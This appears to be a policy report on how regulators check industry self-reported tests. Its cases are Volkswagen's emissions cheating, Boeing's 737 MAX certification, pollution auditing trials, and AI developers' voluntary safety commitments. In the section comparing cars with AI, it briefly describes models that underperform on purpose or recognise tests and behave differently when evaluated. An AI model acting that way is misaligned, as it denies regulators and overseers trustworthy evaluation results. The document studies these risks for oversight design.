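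The EU introduced an on-road test in 2017 and made it compulsory for all new vehicles from September 2019, according to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road and still pass.

A broader reform, Regulation 2018/858, took effect in September 2020. It requires EU countries to check cars already on the market, and lets the European Commission test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) also describes a role for independent testers in enforcement. But the court's *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* warns that high costs might limit independent testing, that the checks would depend on national governments, and that manufacturers might find ways around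 the new tests.

The reform left one conflict of interest in place, since carmakers can still directly pay the technical services that test their new models. The Commission had proposed ending these payments, but Parliament and the member states did not agree, according to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*. The reform does let the Commission suspend or remove a technical service that is too lax.

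Later measurements suggest that testing on the road made the biggest difference. Roadside and on-road measurements have found that diesels approved under the new road test emit far less nitrogen oxide than the models sold just before it. Fuel consumption figures have improved less because they still come from a laboratory test, although a more realistic one. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, based on data from on-board fuel meters. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. The ICCT has found that the gap between official and real-world figures began to widen again after the new laboratory test was introduced.

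### Was it just Volkswagen?

American records already showed that the problem was wider. The Inspector General lists cases involving Chrysler, General Motors and Toyota in 1973, Volkswagen in 1974, General Motors in 1995, Ford and Honda in 1998, and Toyota in 2003. The EPA responded over the years with guidance, stricter disclosure rules and additional test schedules. The extra schedules made the tests more realistic, but manufacturers still knew them in advance. A company prepared to lie could also ignore the disclosure rules.

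Two Japanese companies in the Toyota group falsified test results without using software to recognise a test. Hino, a truck maker, admitted in March 2022 that it had falsified data on engine emissions and fuel economy. A committee that Hino appointed to investigate found misconduct going back to at least 2003. In one case, staff had replaced part of the exhaust system in the middle of a durability test. In January 2025, Hino agreed to plead guilty in the United States, in a settlement worth about $1.6 billion. The Justice Department said Hino engineers had altered test data and had sometimes made up results without running a test.

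Daihatsu, a maker of small cars, falsified mainly safety tests. After a whistleblower's report, an outside committee announced in December 2023 that it had found 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbag with a timer instead of the car's sensor. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules and found no evidence that senior managers had ordered the misconduct. Government tests later cleared most of the affected models for sale. When a test report is false, a regulator therefore can't tell whether the product is safe until someone repeats the test.

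The Japanese government then told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities in their applications. Some were minor, and in some cases the company had used a stricter test than required. Still, dishonest leadership at one firm cannot explain so many kinds of misconduct at so many companies. All of the companies ran their own approval tests under pressure to launch on time, and the regulator seldom repeated those tests under different conditions.

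### How far the comparison with AI goes

Volkswagen's engineers could write software that passed the emissions test because they knew exactly what the test would look like. An AI developer that writes its own evaluation knows even more about it, and could train a model to do badly on those tasks or stop testing once the score is low enough. The EPA responded to Volkswagen by making its tests less predictable. An AI regulator could use tasks the developer has never seen, and the EU's rule on switching off logging is meant to keep the developer from seeing them.

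Under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI developer usually chooses its own outside evaluator, much as a European carmaker chose the technical service that would watch its tests. The Code has stricter rules on independence, but an evaluator that wants more work still has a reason not to upset its client. The West Virginia team had no such reason, because Volkswagen neither chose nor paid it.

That team also had two advantages that AI testers lack. It could get a car without the manufacturer's permission, which an outsider can't do with an unreleased model. It could also measure grams of nitrogen oxides, a unit nobody disputed, and 15 times the limit was clearly too much. If an outside tester got a score of 55% from the model in the invented case, for which the developer reported 30%, the developer could reply that the tester used different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts, and it might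 be right. Volkswagen used weaker excuses to keep regulators from learning the cause for well over a year.

People designed Volkswagen's software to cheat the tests, argued about it in meetings and sent emails that prosecutors later read. An AI model may learn to recognise a test during training without anyone at the developer intending or noticing it, and a law against false statements doesn't cover that case. US emissions law partly solves this problem by defining a defeat device by its effect on emission controls in normal driving. The EPA acknowledges that some defeat devices result from poor design or a failure to understand how engine parts interact. A similar rule for AI could make a developer responsible for a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. But someone would have to measure that difference, and there is no safe equivalent of a road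 test for finding out whether a model would help a real attacker make a biological weapon.

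## Aviation certification: what Boeing reported about the 737 MAX

The flight-control software MCAS contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Unlike Volkswagen, which concealed the software that cheated its emissions tests, Boeing disclosed MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft. But it scattered the information across many documents and did not update its safety analysis after making the software more powerful. Boeing employees also did most of the checking on the FAA's behalf, and the agency had too few experienced engineers to notice what was missing.

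### How a manufacturer acts for its regulator

Before a new model can carry passengers, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. Every aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. In delegated certification, the manufacturer's own staff make many of those findings for the FAA.

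The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Congress allows this so that the FAA can make better use of its limited staff and draw on manufacturers' knowledge of their own products. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit that does this work. Boeing paid the roughly 1,500 members of its unit, but they represented the FAA when they checked test results or approved documents.

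A project starts with certification plans, which explain how the company will show that it meets each rule. The FAA decides which compliance findings to make itself and which to delegate to the unit. Company engineers then run the tests and analyses, unit members check them, and the FAA audits the unit and issues the certificate. The agency is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or safety-critical.

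On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the agency had at first kept, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). After the crashes, the FAA commissioned this review from a team that included NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

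The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. In such cases, a manufacturer needs to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed this rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. Boeing met many of its obligations by revising documents from the previous 737, so no single document described MCAS as a whole.

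### One safety assessment and its assumptions

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push its nose up. MCAS counters this by automatically tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speed too. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the maximum movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees.

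In a safety assessment, engineers list the ways a system can fail, rate how serious each failure would be, and show that the serious ones are rare enough. Boeing based its assessment of MCAS on Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

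| Boeing's assumption | Evidence against it | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| High speed was the critical case | The 2016 redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser much further at low speed | Boeing did not add the change to its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment |
| Pilots would respond within four seconds | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic" | House investigators found no evidence that Boeing's FAA representatives passed this on |
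| Repeated false activations were no worse than one | In 2016 a representative raised concerns about them inside Boeing | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| It was enough to analyse the worst combination of sensor faults | In 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the analysis of combined failures as an internal document |

The four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or just over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A pilot who took 10 seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched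 their autopilots constantly, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the problem. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which its wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Comparing the two would have let it shut off when they disagreed. Boeing had analyzed the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other. It already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed what a false reading from one sensor alone could now do, even though a single fault is much more likely than two at once.

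The way Boeing calculated the risk of failure also made it easier for MCAS to pass. The company rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", a category allowed no more than about once in ten million flight hours. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time, so the system itself only had to fail less than once in 10,000 hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests, and that the industry did not normally use it this way.

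On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second. The FAA's review (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

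### What the FAA's specialists knew

Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the system might do. A specialist could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors fed MCAS or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The review team believed that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis and found that MCAS could overpower the pilots' main means of raising the nose.

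Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan. In March 2016, hours after its managers approved the MCAS redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

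In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The two employees had learned that MCAS now worked at low speed and kept this from the group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

Some of Boeing's omissions broke no rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that the company did not have to share the result of the 10-second simulator test, and argued that the law should require such disclosure. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The reports, then, misled the FAA mainly because they were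 fragmented and out of date. To find the danger, someone had to read the documents together and check what had changed since Revision C, because checking each one for false statements would not have revealed it.

### A regulator that could no longer ask

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. That is about one engineer for every 60 members of Boeing's unit. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the field. The same engineers had to review the work the FAA had kept and audit the work it had delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that these engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had too little involvement. A shortage of engineers encourages an agency to delegate more, and engineers who no longer review designs have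 fewer chances to learn how a new system works.

The FAA had also received warnings about its oversight. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in 2015 that the agency had no adequate way to decide how many people it needed to oversee companies' certification units. FAA inspectors often reported paperwork errors rather than problems that could affect a critical system. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits months or years after a company approved its own design were unlikely to find an unsafe feature.

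FAA engineers who objected could not count on their managers' support. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which managers overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much. The survey followed two crashes and a public scandal, so hindsight probably influenced the answers somewhat.

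Some members of Boeing's unit reported pressure before the crashes. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA staff who interviewed unit members also reported a problem with undue pressure, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Members were supposed to try to solve a problem inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA. If they contacted an FAA engineer about a technical question, they had to send their unit a summary of the conversation.

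Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose investigation began under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running those tests to decide whether the aircraft could fly again, and they examined an assumption about pilot response times that had already proved wrong. A test run by the regulator is not independent if the company can prepare the pilots who take it.

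### The defence of delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend ending the practice. It held that even extensive delegation does not make flying less safe if the regulator stays engaged. Ending delegation would be very expensive. To replace 1,500 company specialists with its own, the FAA would need more than 30 times the staff of its Boeing office, and it would have to hire many of them from Boeing. Once at the FAA, these specialists would gradually lose touch with the design work that made them useful.

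The safety record is the best argument for delegation. US airlines flew between 10.5 and 11 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident in those nine years. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% over two decades. But better training, maintenance and air traffic control also made flying safer, and many of the aircraft in service had been certified before the FAA set up the present system. The record is strong evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence of what happens when the regulator's share of the work shrinks as far as it did on the 737 MAX.

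A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also defended the process. Experts it interviewed agreed that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer design. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet modern rules on crew alerts. The committee did want the FAA to look harder at the combined effect of several changes on a crew. Even if the FAA had assessed MCAS as part of a new aircraft, it could still have missed the danger if it had received the same scattered documents.

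### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot, and about important changes to such a system. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It approves the individual members of a company's unit, who have the right to speak to the FAA directly. The FAA can fine a company that interferes with their work.

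These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they cannot guarantee that companies will follow them. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference harder, but the company could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through their pay.

By then Boeing had also had a failure in its factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. Workers had opened the panel, known as a door plug, to allow a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so no inspector knew to check it. The paperwork, like the MCAS assessment, described the aircraft as it had been before a change.

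The FAA then sent inspectors into the factory for six weeks, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits. FAA head Mike Whitaker told the Senate that June that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The Inspector General later found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production that limited the agency's ability to find and resolve problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. Two months after the 2020 reform law passed, the Inspector General had found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

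The FAA could also take back work it had delegated to Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of the work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. That month it also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards so Boeing could deliver it on time. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Shepardson 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The certificates confirm that each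 aircraft matches an approved design, so the decision does not give Boeing more power over the approval of new designs.

Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department and Boeing then agreed to a settlement that included a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request but criticised the settlement.

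In October 2026, eight years after the Lion Air crash, the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the 737 MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, these include another source of data on the angle of the wings, to guard against faulty sensors.

### Where AI differs

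Aviation has settled design standards, but AI has almost none. An FAA engineer who had known how MCAS worked could have compared it with published guidance on sensors and failure rates. A regulator reading an AI developer's report usually has only the threshold the developer chose. The regulator must also judge whether that threshold makes sense, so it would need more expertise to question the report than the FAA needed. The European AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, fewer than the FAA office that could not keep up with Boeing.

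The four-second assumption shows that expertise is still needed even when there are standards. A similar assumption in AI might be that a few weeks of testing will reveal everything an attacker could get from a model. If a regulator put that assumption in its guidance without evidence, every developer could rely on it in good faith.

Members of Boeing's unit had a legal duty to the FAA, even if some of them performed it poorly. Employees who test an AI developer's models normally work only for the developer. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer, are more independent of the company but don't make findings on a government's behalf. Neither California nor the EU requires approval before a model's release, so regulators there can't withhold a certificate until a developer answers their questions, as the FAA could have done with Boeing.

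AI models also change faster than aircraft, and in both California and the EU the developer is the first to decide whether a change is big enough to report. Boeing made the same kind of decision when it left its assessment at Revision C. Suppose the developer in the invented virus case tests its model without search tools, reports 18 successes out of 60, and adds the tools a month later. If it considers the change minor, the regulator will keep relying on an accurate score for the version without search tools, which people no longer use.

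Small changes can add up unnoticed under the exemption for "similarly safe" models in the EU's Code of Practice, a weakness that reviewers also found in aviation's rule for changed products. A regulator could guard against this by asking for one current document that describes the whole system and lists every change since the last full test. It would still need someone who could recognise from that document a flaw comparable to the 737 MAX flight-control software's reliance on a single sensor.

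## Field experiments and statistical tests of reported measurements

Investigators examined Volkswagen and Boeing because something had already gone wrong, so those cases can't show how common misreporting is or which remedy would have prevented it. Answering those questions requires comparing similar companies under different rules, or comparing a company's reported figure with one the company did not control. Economists have done both, mostly in pollution control.

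### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

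But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

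To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges take measurements at some of the plants those auditors covered. The auditors had reported particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit in 73% of plants, and above the limit in only 7%. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

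Bunching, a cluster of readings just under a limit, can have innocent causes. Plants may clean up only as much as they must, or a regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case the colleges would have found the same cluster, but they didn't. Some of the colleges' readings were far lower than the auditors', probably because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a figure that just passed than to measure and document a very low one.

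Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

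Pollution from plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because they discharged less into water. But the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants risked the most severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when it exceeded the limit by less than half.

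Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison over time was not part of the random design. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

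### Auditors with something to sell

Evidence from Italy supports random assignment on its own. In 2011 Italy began assigning municipal auditors at random instead of letting mayors choose them. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that municipalities' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, especially where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors. The improvement was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a regulator that considers only independence could lose some of the benefit.

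When clients can choose their inspector, competition can make inspectors more lenient. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* reports that in Chile, where private companies inspect vehicles, misreporting appeared as soon as inspectors had to compete. Giving each local market to a single company lowered approval rates without making the service worse. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of many kinds of auditors and found more leniency towards long-standing clients and clients to whom the auditor could sell other services.

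### When the monitor is off

Accurate measurements can also mislead if the polluter knows when they will take place. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many stations measure particulates only every sixth day to save money, and it publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

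The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, which put the county at risk of penalties. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a station on the six-day schedule closed. On monitored days, local governments were about 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning asking people to drive less, which may explain part of the gap. The gap was too small to distinguish from zero around stations that measured every third day, so more frequent checks may remove most of the problem.

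In China, local officials reported air quality to the central government, which considered the results when deciding promotions. From 2012, the central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the change. Reported levels of coarse particulates immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average after the change. The instruments for measuring these particulates were the same, and satellite data showed no jump, so the old reports had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held when they treated the weather data differently.

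*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that air pollution monitors in China gave officials better information, which led to more enforcement against local companies and less pollution overall.

Some cities then got around the new system, for example by spraying water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government transferred the stations to six private companies that it selected and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving other work to the company that ran their stations. The probability that a city had awarded its monitoring company such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellites detected no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that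 in these cities, collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform.

The central government had chosen and paid the monitors, in line with the Gujarat trial's recommendations, but it had not stopped the cities from paying them for something else.

### Self-reports and inspections in Norway

An experiment in Norway compared companies' own reports with official inspections. In 2007 the country's environmental agency began checking about 2,000 companies that imported goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics, that might contain hazardous substances. It chose at random which to inspect and which to ask for a self-audit. Both groups had to answer the same questions, but officials filled in the form during inspections, while companies doing a self-audit filled it in themselves and returned it by post.

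Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that the agency found violations at 54% of the companies in 114 inspections and at 30% in 420 self-audits. The agency had assigned the two methods at random, so the true violation rates should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore missed more than two fifths of the violations that inspections would have found. Some companies may not have understood the rules, and the experiment can't distinguish ignorance from deceit.

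Still, three in ten companies returned a form that revealed a violation, and filling it in seems to have reduced later violations. Among companies that had not been checked the year before, 41% had a violation. The rate was 12 percentage points lower after a self-audit and 28 points lower after an inspection. A self-audit costs the agency much less than an inspection, so it could be worth using on companies it would otherwise never check.

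The agency also sent letters to some randomly chosen companies announcing more checks, but this did not reduce violations. Telle suggests that companies expected only a warning for a first offence, since the agency normally punished only companies that ignored a warning. In the formula for deterring a lie, the announcement raised p, the probability of being caught, but F, the fine for a first offence, stayed close to zero.

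Tax returns are a more encouraging example of self-reporting. Telle cites research in which audits found evasion of about 2.8% of tax owed in Denmark and 4% in the United States, although other estimates of underreporting are close to 20%. Unlike the Norwegian agency, tax authorities can compare a return with information from third parties, such as employers and banks.

### Finding traces in the reports

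A regulator can sometimes find signs of misreporting in the reports themselves. To test for bunching, it counts the readings in a narrow band on each side of the limit. If nobody is manipulating the figures, the two counts should be similar. Suppose 40 reports fall within the two bands, 32 just below the limit and 8 just above. If each report were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 32 or more falling below would be about 1 in 11,000.

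Other patterns can also justify a closer look, but each has possible innocent causes.

| Pattern | What to compare it with | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many readings just below a limit | Readings just above it, or back-checks | Companies do only enough to pass |
| Better results on scheduled test days | A separate measure on other days | Work or traffic follows the same schedule |
| A jump when the reporting system changes | A source that the change did not affect | New instruments or a change of season |
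| One station disagrees with its neighbours | Other stations nearby | A local source of pollution |

China's automated system compares nearby stations and sends an alert when they disagree. A lack of bunching does not prove that reports are honest. Earlier researchers had found suspicious clusters in Chinese data at an index value of 100, but they could not tell whether officials were also changing figures far from that value. The jump in reported values after automation showed Greenstone and colleagues that the problem was much wider.

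### Why these tests rarely work on AI models

Most of these methods need far more reports than AI developers produce. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 audit readings. If 15 developers each released one model a year and tested it for four risks, a regulator would receive 60 scores a year. Perhaps four would be close to a threshold. Even if all four were just below it, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The developers would also have used different tests and thresholds, so the regulator would first have to convert the scores to a common scale.

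A randomised trial would have the same problem. Suppose a regulator let eight developers choose their own evaluators and assigned evaluators to another eight. At the rates found in Gujarat, the regulator could expect about two false reports in the first group and probably none in the second. But if two of the 16 developers were going to file false reports under either system, both would end up in the first group by chance about 23% of the time.

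A single evaluation contains more data, if the regulator can get the logs. In the invented virus case, suppose the developer's automated marker marked 60 answers and wrongly rejected 15 correct ones. A regulator that re-marked a random 20% of the answers, the same share as in Gujarat, would check 12 and have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. The check would not reveal a second run that the developer had left out.

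The findings on who chooses and pays the checker apply to AI better than the statistical methods do. The same Gujarat audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, and that incentive is not specific to pollution. A regulator could assign AI evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all developers support, and have someone else repeat part of their work. The Chinese case suggests it would also need to watch for consulting contracts and other payments from developers. Random assignment works less well if only a few evaluators are competent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators would with a frontier model.

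Back-checks are harder to copy in AI regulation. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney with the same method and get a result in milligrams per cubic metre. An outsider with the same model, tasks and settings could also repeat a developer's test and confirm that the model had scored 30%, but the repeat test would share any weakness in the developer's prompts. The outsider could avoid this by using better prompts, but the developer could then dispute the comparison. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the satellites, which gave researchers in China and the United States a rough second measurement without anyone's permission.

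## What developers promised and what their published reports contain

AI developers publish too few test results for researchers to run the statistical checks that exposed false pollution readings. Researchers have instead compared what developers published with what they had promised, and counted how many of the details readers need are included in a system card.

### From the White House to the Paris Call

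In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about dangerous abilities with governments and with one another, and to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests.

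These commitments covered a limited set of models. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July version covered only models more powerful than anything already released, so a company that lagged behind its rivals could have released many models without owing a report on any of them. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which still left out smaller and cheaper ones. The White House created no system for monitoring the companies and no penalty for breaking a promise. It announced that the administration would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action to keep Americans safe".

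In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

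The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contain broad exceptions. A company may withhold information from the public if it judges that the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should then give more detail to "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where it is headquartered, but only "as appropriate", which the company also decides. It can later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments do not list what companies should share at each stage, so Belfield (2025) took up that question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*.

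The latest promises are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on November 9, 2026. Developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also commit to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The White House commitments had included external red-teaming without that qualification, though only for the models they covered. Companies could instead cite a stronger passage of the Paris Call, which commits all signatories to follow safety standards recognised by national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

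The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Doing so would make it much easier for outsiders to compare developers' results. But the Paris Call sets no deadline, and the signatories decide which findings are sensitive.

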